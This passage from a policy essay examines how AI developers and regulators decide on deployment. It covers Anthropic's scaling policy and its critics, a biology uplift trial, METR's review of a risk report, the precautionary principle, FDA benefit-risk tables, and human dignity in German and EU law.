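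Anthropic has since delayed in this way. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had taken the company's stock market filing as a sign that it would not slow down alone. It is too early to know whether any rival will follow.

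### What the critics say

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argue that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying deployment anyway will not have the same effect.

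They nevertheless came to a more positive view. They agree that the collective action problem is real and doubt that Anthropic would ever have kept its promise to pause. Under the old policy, the company would have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when the risk was large. They prefer an honest policy to a strict one that nobody follows. But they also think a company that blames the collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei partly addresses this in his essay, where he proposes legislation to pace development across the whole frontier.

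Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that the policy sets no conditions that must be met before a release. Anthropic promises to make strong arguments for safety in some situations, but it also decides whether its arguments are strong. He thinks a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that they are.

He also points out a gap in the commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic makes no such commitment if a strong competitor has weak safeguards, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely case. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

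The gap matters more now. These commitments cover models above Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than current ones. If leading developers are as close together as Amodei says, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a lead, so the commitment to delay when ahead may never apply.

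### Anthropic's rule for marginal-risk arguments

Anthropic's policy permits marginal-risk arguments but requires the company to account for them in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It has to say so when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. Further duties apply if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead. The report then has to cover four subjects:

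- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models in use or making more capable ones, including benefits for safety research and policy
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve it. Williams and Freund say this approval is necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but the policy requires it only when that role is major. The policy does not define "a major role", so executives have some room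 to avoid the extra approval.

The four subjects cover some premises of the argument better than others. The competitive analysis shows whether rivals have equally dangerous systems, and the account of advocacy shows whether Anthropic tried to change what they do. But none of them requires the company to consider how rivals would respond if it held back. The policy also defines marginal risk by comparison with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which assumes that rivals will go ahead.

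METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, suggested a stricter rule in 2023. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, a developer may continue despite unacceptable risk only after it has exhausted other ways of preventing the danger from its rivals, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It must also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften this, because he thinks the evidence will rarely be clear enough for such a declaration. But under the milder rule, Anthropic must describe its advocacy but doesn't have to show that it tried everything else.

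The Trust's approval may also be a weaker check than it seems. Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### How other rules set the baseline

Other developers also have marginal-risk rules. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model uniquely enables the catastrophe, so each could pass the test because the other exists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards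 stronger than the rival's.

The US government no longer treats open weights mainly as a possible danger. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 (2025), uses a baseline that does not change when rival developers release new models. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere other than in an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore discount information found in a public library, but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot.

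The EU's Code of Practice lets developers skip some work, such as independent external evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. A developer could not use a rival's reckless release as the reference, because it must know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it, and must have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

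## What evidence can settle and what needs a value judgement

A developer and a regulator who agree on a baseline can still read the same test results and disagree about releasing a system. If one of them has the facts wrong, better evidence can settle the dispute. But they may also agree on the facts and differ on how much harm a benefit is worth, or on how sure anyone should be before taking the risk, which are value judgements that experiments can't settle.

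### Four questions in one decision

Anyone who decides whether to deploy an AI system has to answer four questions.

| Question | What evidence can settle | What needs a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the harm? | How often attackers succeed with and without the system | Which harms to look for |
| How large is the benefit? | How many patients recover, how many flaws get repaired | Which improvements count, and for whom |
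| How do the two trade off? | What people would pay to avoid a risk | How much harm a given benefit can justify |
| How sure must one be before acting? | How often a test gives the wrong answer | Which wrong answer would be worse |

The likelihood of harm is mainly an empirical question, and the trade-off is mainly a question of what people ought to do. The size of the benefit and the required certainty each involve both kinds of question. Surveys can inform even the trade-off. For example, a survey could show whether people would pay more to avoid a death from cancer than other deaths, as HSE assumed, but not whether a regulator should follow their wishes.

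### The 1983 separation

In the early 1980s, critics accused American agencies of letting politics distort their estimates of the cancer risk from chemicals. At Congress's direction, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied the problem. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment (estimating a risk) from risk management (deciding what to do about it).

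Risk assessment has four steps. For a chemical, scientists ask whether it can cause cancer, how the risk rises with the dose and how many people receive each dose. They then combine the answers into an estimate. For an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the matching questions are whether it can help at all, how much its help raises the chance of success and how many dangerous people can use it. Risk management then considers the estimate along with costs, politics and public values.

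The committee wanted to stop officials from adjusting an estimate to suit the decision they preferred, but it did not recommend moving the scientists into a separate organisation. It also did not claim that assessment was pure science. At dozens of points, the data are insufficient and assessors have to choose an assumption, such as how to estimate the risk of low doses in people from the effects of high doses in rats. The committee recommended that agencies write down these choices in advance as guidelines.

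This distinction has carried over into AI risk management. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation determines how likely and severe a harm is (risk analysis), then decides whether that is acceptable using criteria it has already set (risk evaluation).

### Inductive risk

Thirty years earlier, the philosopher Richard Rudner had argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that science can't be kept free of value judgements in this way. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of acting on a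 wrong empirical conclusion inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide how to act on it. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 14 per cent has to accept that 14 per cent is the right figure, and the evidence for that is also incomplete.

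In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas applied the argument to an earlier stage of research. One of her examples is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours, and some slides were borderline. Counting these as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while counting them as harmless may leave people exposed to a poison. Three groups of experts read the slides over twelve years and reached different counts.

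Jeffrey's reply is weaker here, because a regulator who receives only the final count cannot undo the choices behind it. The pathologists could and should report borderline slides separately, but a large study involves hundreds of such choices, and nobody can report them all. AI testers make such choices too, for instance when they decide how many days to spend trying to get dangerous help from a model before concluding that it can't provide any.

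Douglas thinks values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it. On this view, the 1983 separation can't be complete, but it still helps guard against wishful thinking.

### A trial with 153 novices

Many people fear that AI could help people with no scientific training make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this fear in a real laboratory, with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

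The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6 per cent). The first group was therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with the models making success much less likely, but also with them making it more than two and a half times as likely.

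The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range still ran from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

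The models date from June to August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer one before the eight weeks ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models, better tools and more skilled users could increase the effect. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

This trial found no significant effect, but it does not rule out a large one. Which of these facts a developer should act on depends on the consequences of being wrong.

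### The same result, two decisions

Suppose a developer runs a similar trial on a new model. Beforehand, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it doubles a novice's odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so a dangerous model would pass 64 per cent of the time. A harmless model would pass 95 per cent of the time. The new model passes. The probability that it is dangerous is now:

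(0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.128 / 0.888 ≈ 14 per cent

The developer can make two mistakes. It can release a dangerous model, which causes expected damage R, or withhold a harmless one, which loses benefits worth W. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has the lower expected cost when:

p × R < (1 − p) × W, or p < W / (W + R)

Suppose W is $400 million. If the developer offers the model only to supervised university laboratories, where staff would notice most misuse, R might be $100 million. Release is then justified as long as p is below 80 per cent, and 14 per cent is well below that. If the developer offers the model to everyone, R might be $10 billion. The limit then falls to 3.8 per cent, so the same test result justifies refusing release.

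A better trial could change the second decision. If it had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous model, a pass would lower p to 2.6 per cent, and the developer could release the model to everyone. But nobody can say how large the trial needs to be without first judging how bad each mistake would be. The decision also depends on the starting estimate. A developer that began at 5 per cent would be at 3.4 per cent after a pass in the weaker trial, which would already be low enough to release the model to everyone.

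### A survey of 16 staff

Some evidence about AI is much weaker than a trial with 153 people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 assessed, among other dangers, whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could take over scientific research and development. Anthropic concluded that the model could not, and that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low.

Several of Anthropic's tests could no longer support this conclusion because the model did too well on them. It scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tests had set that threshold by judgement. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

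In the survey, staff judged how likely it was that, with three months of modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest answer they could choose was "below 50 per cent", so someone who thought the chance was 2 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 per cent. By the formula above, a cutoff of 50 per cent makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad. Yet Anthropic writes that the stakes of automated research could be several times those of any other danger in its report. The company could reply that a model able to do research will not necessarily cause a catastrophe, but it would need separate evidence for that.

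Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the answers that suggest danger can correct false alarms and not missed dangers, just as Douglas's pathologists would not find missed cancers by looking again only at the slides they had called cancer.

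METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI does for their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Its other criticism is that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaces every researcher. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress might still become very fast.

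Even so, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from this model was very low. It cited its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. On METR's account, Anthropic reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. Some of the better evidence came only from months of public use, so Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it asked for no deletions. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that report but had not.

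### Precaution and the burden of proof

When evidence is this weak, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't prove that the model is dangerous or that it is safe, so it would not be enough to stop a release if critics had to prove danger, or to allow one if the developer had to prove safety.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) would have the developer write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Reviewers would assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft already write safety cases. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, and that critics think they can create false confidence.

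The precautionary principle is a more general rule for acting under uncertainty, and it has a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not delay cost-effective measures just because the science is incomplete. Few people object to this version, but it settles little, because a developer can accept it and still argue that a particular safeguard costs too much.

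The strong version of the precautionary principle prohibits any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and activists, comes close to this and places the burden of proof on those supporters.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of their disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For the medical research model, publishing the weights might lead to a pandemic and withholding them might delay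 a cure, so the strong version would prohibit both.

One reply is that the principle applies only to actions, and that a developer does no harm by withholding a model. This may work for the developer, but it is less convincing for a regulator, because banning a useful product is an action and the regulator is responsible both for patients the product could harm and for those it could help.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a better reply in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He limits the principle to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in disaster. In those cases, we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. These limits prevent the paralysis that Sunstein describes, but they also exclude many decisions about AI, because people care a great deal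 about potential gains such as a cure for cancer.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds a consistency requirement that the harm a precaution might cause be judged by the same standard as the danger it is meant to prevent. If the mere possibility of a pandemic is enough to ban the medical model, the ban must also be rejected, because it might prevent a cure. The regulator therefore has to demand stronger evidence of harm, such as a plausible way for attackers to succeed, until the principle permits at least one option. The principle then becomes usable, but the regulator has to examine the evidence on both sides, much as it would if it weighed risks against benefits and counted disasters more heavily. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes, where waiting can have a value of its own.

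### The FDA's two columns

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines while much about them is still uncertain. FDA explains in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) that a company has to provide substantial evidence that its drug works. The company also has to show that the drug is safe. Because every drug can have side effects, this means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

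In 2012, Congress required the FDA to compare a drug's benefits and risks in a structured way. The agency uses a table, which the consultancy Prometrika reproduces on its page *Benefit Risk Assessments for New Drug and Biological Products*. The table has rows for the patient's condition, existing treatments, the benefits and the risks. One column contains the evidence and its uncertainties, and another contains the agency's conclusions and reasons. The FDA publishes its completed reviews after approval.

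A regulator could fill in a similar table for an AI laboratory assistant, here with figures from Hong and colleagues' trial and invented conclusions.

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Need | With the internet alone, 5 of 76 novices completed the core tasks | Real but not urgent, since universities can train people |
| Existing tools | Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model | Users have a fair alternative |
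| Benefit | 69 per cent grew cells successfully with language models and 55 per cent without, which could be chance | Probably modest |
| Risk and safeguards | No clear effect on the core tasks, but a large one is possible and the models are old | Open to vetted laboratories only, until a larger trial is finished |

A critic can accept everything in the evidence column and still reject a conclusion, perhaps because she thinks students urgently need better training. Both sides then know they disagree about values. If a new trial is published, the regulator can also see which conclusions to reconsider.

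The FDA has no formula for the final step, which it calls an informed judgement. The agency tolerates less risk from a preventive medicine for healthy people than from a drug for patients with no other treatment. It can also approve a drug and require further studies afterwards, which is useful for uncertainties that only wide use can resolve, such as rare side effects.

The table does not eliminate inductive risk, because someone still chooses which studies to include and how to describe them. It is also harder to complete for AI, because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, while the FDA judges a drug for the uses on its label. The closest parallel may be opioid painkillers, for which the agency also considers misuse by people the drug was never meant for.

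### Why benefits are harder to measure

The FDA will not approve a drug without evidence of its benefit, but AI developers have no similar obligation. Their safety policies call for tests of dangerous capabilities, but few rules require them to measure how much good a model does. Developers can also run many of the risk tests before release, whereas most benefits depend on what millions of people later do with the model.

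Caputo and colleagues add that many benefits are indirect and spread across many people. AI will probably contribute to medical breakthroughs, but it is very hard to predict how much any one system will help cure cancer. Even when economic growth can be estimated well, it is not measured in the same unit as deaths in a terrorist attack.

Anthropic's February report shows the imbalance, with more than 70 pages on four kinds of catastrophic risk and about four pages on benefits. The benefits include discounts for charities and safety methods that other companies can copy, but Anthropic does not estimate how much good any of them does. It still concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". This is defensible if the risks are as low as Anthropic believes, because even a modest benefit would then be enough. Anthropic expects the benefits to matter more to its argument if the risks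 rise. But it admits that its work may speed up AI development everywhere, and that it does not know whether this makes the world safer or more dangerous.

When nobody has measured the benefits of AI systems, decisions about deploying them can err in either direction. A cautious regulator may ignore the unmeasured benefits and block too many systems, while a developer may assume the benefits are large enough to justify release and deploy too many. Better research on risk will not necessarily help. Suppose experts estimate a model's annual damage at $50 million to $200 million and its annual benefits at $20 million to $2 billion. Even if they established that the damage is exactly $100 million, they still would not know whether the benefits exceed it, so they would learn more by studying the benefits.

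One study can sometimes provide evidence about both risks and benefits. Hong and colleagues' trial does so because help with laboratory work could be useful to a terrorist as well as to a biology student. A developer that cites the trial to show that its model adds little risk should also admit that it has little evidence that the model teaches laboratory skills.

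## Human dignity as a limit on weighing

Measuring a system's benefits helps a regulator only where the law allows those benefits to count. European law sometimes excludes them because it treats human dignity as a constraint. What this constraint forbids is hard to define, and the constraint is even harder to apply to an AI system that might violate it but probably never will.

### Price and dignity

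The idea comes largely from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. If something has a price, an equivalent can replace it, as when the owner of a wrecked car buys another. A person has dignity because no equivalent could replace her. Kant concluded that we must never treat people merely as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but the driver has agreed to the trip and earns his living from it. A robber who makes him drive at gunpoint uses him merely as a means.

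Cost-benefit analysis can be compatible with this rule because it relies on the prices people put on small risks to themselves, as when they buy a cheaper car with fewer airbags. It conflicts with the rule when someone uses the totals to decide that particular people should die so that a larger number can live.

Germany adopted its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1949, after the Nazi dictatorship. Its first article declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Parliament cannot remove this principle even by amending the constitution. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009, opens with almost the same words. Neither text defines dignity, but German courts usually ask whether the state has treated a person as a mere object.

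### Absolute and relative dignity

If dignity is absolute, nothing can justify violating it, so a court that finds a violation decides the case without reaching the final step of proportionality analysis. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court officially takes this view.

Swiss law treats human dignity as absolute, but its gene technology law treats the dignity of animals and plants as relative, meaning that overriding interests can justify infringing it. Hehemann considers only a small core of animal dignity untouchable. This core rules out highly cruel treatment or killing, denying an animal its essential natural needs, and using it exclusively as an instrument.

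Judges can also treat dignity as one value among others and weigh it much as they weigh privacy or free speech. Robert Alexy, whose formula for weighing rights appeared earlier, argues that even German judges do this without admitting it. In 1977 the Constitutional Court held that a prisoner serving a life sentence must have a real chance of regaining his freedom, but that the state does not violate his dignity by holding him for as long as he remains dangerous. Alexy points out that the judges had to consider public safety before they could say whether the state had violated the prisoner's dignity. In his view, dignity seems absolute because it outweighs other values in almost every conflict.

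Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, openly accepts that the right to dignity can be weighed. In *Human Dignity* (2015), he distinguishes this right from dignity as a value, which guides how judges interpret every other right. Israeli judges have read the right broadly enough to include family life and a minimum standard of living, so the state must be able to limit it through proportionate laws. Barak thinks that where the right to dignity is absolute, courts have to read it narrowly, because otherwise the government could hardly act.

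A broad right to dignity would apply to many AI systems, but a developer could justify infringing it by showing large benefits, whereas a narrow and absolute right would apply to few systems and would hold regardless of their benefits.

### The 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft

On 5 January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's headquarters. The police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed without resisting arrest. This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Germany to pass its Aviation Security Act of 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

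Six people challenged the provision, arguing that they flew often and might one day be on such a plane. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void, partly on the ground that the Basic Law did not let the armed forces use military weapons against a disaster inside Germany. The Court relaxed that rule in 2012 for exceptional catastrophes, but its ruling on dignity still stands.

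That ruling starts from the situation of the passengers and crew, who cannot escape or influence what happens to them. The hijackers already treat them as objects. If the state shoots them down, it does the same, because it kills them as a means of saving others and decides on its own whether they will live. The judges considered several arguments for allowing this:

- **Passengers consent when they board.** The judges dismissed this as a fiction with no basis in reality.
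- **They will die anyway.** The judges replied that a person's dignity does not depend on how long she has left to live. They added that nobody on the ground can usually be sure that the passengers are doomed.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** For the judges, this argument itself turned people into parts of a thing.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** The judges agreed, but held that it may do so only by means the constitution permits.

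The judges asked what the state may do to the passengers, so the number of people on the ground made no difference. They regarded every life as equally valuable, but this would have favoured the larger group only if they had compared totals.

The judges reached the opposite conclusion about an aircraft with only attackers on board. Attackers can save themselves at any time by turning away, so a state that holds them responsible for their choice still treats them as persons. The judges applied the full proportionality test and found that saving lives could justify shooting the aircraft down. They still struck down the provision for such cases, because the federation had no power to enact it.

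### Objections to the judgment

The passengers may lose only a few minutes of life, while the people on the ground lose decades. The judges doubted that the passengers were doomed, and in most cases that is a good answer. Pilots told them that an interceptor can get only a limited view of a suspicious aircraft, so the hijackers' intentions remain guesswork until the end. Passengers may also save themselves, as those on the fourth plane tried to do on 11 September. But this answer would fail if the evidence were clear. The judges would then have only the principle that the remaining length of a life does not matter. A passenger with two minutes left might reject that principle herself if her children were in the building.

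Critics can also deny that the state uses the passengers as a means in Kant's sense. The air force would fire at the same aircraft if it were empty, and the passengers' deaths save no one. Their deaths look more like a side effect than like the robber's use of the driver. The judges' better point is that, whether or not the deaths are useful, the state decides to kill innocent people who have no say and cannot escape.

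A third complaint is that a state that does not fire abandons the people on the ground, who are just as innocent and helpless. The judges treated the duty not to kill as stricter than the duty to protect. Many people share that view, but cost-benefit analysis excludes it by counting a death the same however it comes about.

The judges did not decide whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself, or whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would give it. A criminal court might excuse him afterwards because of the pressure he was under, but parliament may not authorise the killing in advance.

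This difference between excusing an act and authorising it matters for AI because developers and regulators decide beforehand how a system should behave.

### The German ethics code for automated driving

Self-driving cars forced Germany to make such decisions. In 2016 the transport minister appointed fourteen experts under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, to write an ethics code. Their report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) contains twenty rules, two of which seem to conflict.

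Under Rule 2, licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Unavoidable residual risks do not rule out licensing under Rule 3 if the overall balance of risks is positive. The cars can therefore be licensed even though some people may die in accidents that a human driver would have avoided.

For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 forbids selecting victims by age, sex or physical condition, or offsetting one victim against another. The people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it, so a car may not swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its two occupants. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

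The Commission distinguishes human drivers from programmers. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find that he was not to blame. Judges reach that conclusion afterwards, based on all the circumstances of the case. A programmer has to write a general rule in advance, so she cannot rely on that excuse.

Traffic Technology Today reports that the German cabinet adopted a plan to put the code into practice. A 2021 law on autonomous driving closely followed part of the code, requiring cars to give human life priority over property and forbidding them to weigh lives by personal characteristics when they cannot avoid endangering somebody.

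### Whether the two driving rules are consistent

Licensing by total harm looks like offsetting on a large scale. If automated cars cut annual deaths from 3,000 to 1,000, some of the 1,000 will be people whom human drivers would not have killed. The regulator has accepted their deaths because a larger number of other people survive.

The Commission answers that nobody knows who these people will be. If the programming lowers the risk for every road user equally, it is in the interest of even those who later die. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, gives a similar answer in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He argues that the people in a hijacked aircraft are real people the state can identify,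 while a programmer reduces casualties without knowing who the victims will be.

This answer works only if everyone's risk falls, which rule 2 does not require. Suppose human drivers kill 2,500 car occupants and 500 pedestrians each year, and automated cars would kill 400 occupants and 600 pedestrians.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 2,500 | 400 |
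| People on foot | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The total falls by two thirds, so the cars pass rule 2. But the risk to pedestrians rises by a fifth, and someone who never travels by car bears that added risk without gaining anything, so the programme was not in her interest. A regulator could make the rules consistent by requiring that no large group of road users face a higher risk than before.

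Lütge's distinction has another weakness. When the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, it did not know who would be on a hijacked plane either. If people are as likely to be in a threatened building as on a hijacked plane, the Act lowered everyone's risk and should have been acceptable by his reasoning, but the Court struck it down.

The actions each rule requires distinguish the cases better. A car that brakes early and keeps its distance reduces deaths without directing harm at anyone. A car that swerves into a bystander, like an air force that fires on passengers, kills someone to save others. On this reading, rule 2 allows a technology that will cause some accidental deaths, but rule 9 forbids designing it to sacrifice people deliberately.

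The Commission could not agree on one remaining case, in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car cannot save them all. The report calls it reasonable to choose the course in which the fewest people die, but the Court refused to apply this reasoning to passengers on a hijacked plane, who are also already in immediate danger. The Commission recommended further study.

### Dignity in the EU AI Act

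Several prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, rest partly on dignity. The Act's preamble describes manipulative, exploitative and social control practices as contrary to the EU's values, starting with respect for human dignity. Three of the bans are especially close to the idea that nobody may treat a person as a mere object:

- **Manipulation.** An AI system may not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them into a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.
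- **Exploitation of vulnerability.** It may not distort the behaviour of people by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.
- **Social scoring.** Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personality and then treat them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did.

Unlike the ban on live facial recognition by the police, these bans list no purposes that justify an exception. Suppose a city finds that people who return library books late are also more likely to fall behind on their rent. The city could not legally use an AI score based on library records to refuse them housing, even if this would save millions in unpaid rent.

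But applying the definitions still requires some weighing. An app that uses hidden cues to help smokers quit manipulates them, but it probably causes no significant harm and so falls outside the ban. A strict Kantian would still object to it. In social scoring, a regulator has to weigh bad treatment against the behaviour to decide whether it is disproportionate. The rule against bad treatment in unrelated contexts is closer to an absolute limit, because it applies even when the treatment is proportionate.

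Consistent with Alexy's account, the legislature considered harms and benefits when it drew the boundary of each ban, but a company cannot reopen the question by showing that its product is unusually useful. This protects people more firmly than case-by-case weighing if the legislature drew the boundary in the right place.

### The dignity argument against autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its bans do not apply to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns made dignity central to the case against them, first in a 2013 report he wrote as a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings. He argued that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life. If an algorithm makes the decision, nobody considers the victim as a person, and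 the victim cannot appeal to anybody's humanity. On this view, such weapons would be wrong even if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied that people invoke dignity too readily and should keep it for grave wrongs to particular individuals. He argues that it makes little difference to the person under attack whether the bomb comes from a piloted or an autonomous aircraft, and that the crew of a high-altitude bomber doesn't consider each victim as a person either.

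Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist and critic of these weapons, partly agrees. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), she accepts that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but finds that other weapons and technologies do so too. Because "dignity" also has several meanings, she advises opponents not to rely on it alone. They can also argue that the weapons may fail to tell soldiers from civilians, that humans should keep control, and that wars may become more likely.

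Birnbacher's comparison is strongest if dignity depends on what the victim experiences, but the German judges did not think it does. A passenger would die whether the state or the hijacker brought the plane down, and the judges objected to the way the state decided over her life. Heyns can make the same objection to a weapon that kills on the basis of a sensor reading.

But the judgment supports only a limited version of his argument. The court allowed the state to shoot attackers because they could avert the shot by giving up. Using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender removes that possibility, and so treats even an enemy soldier as an object. A weapon that could reliably recognise surrender would meet this objection, though not Heyns's demand for a human decision. The law of war already forbids attacking people who surrender, so a critic can make the point without mentioning dignity,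 and Sharkey's advice holds here too.

### Whether dignity adds anything to autonomy

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin went further in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. She argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vague restatements of respect for persons or for their autonomy. She said this principle already requires doctors to obtain consent, protect confidentiality and avoid discrimination.

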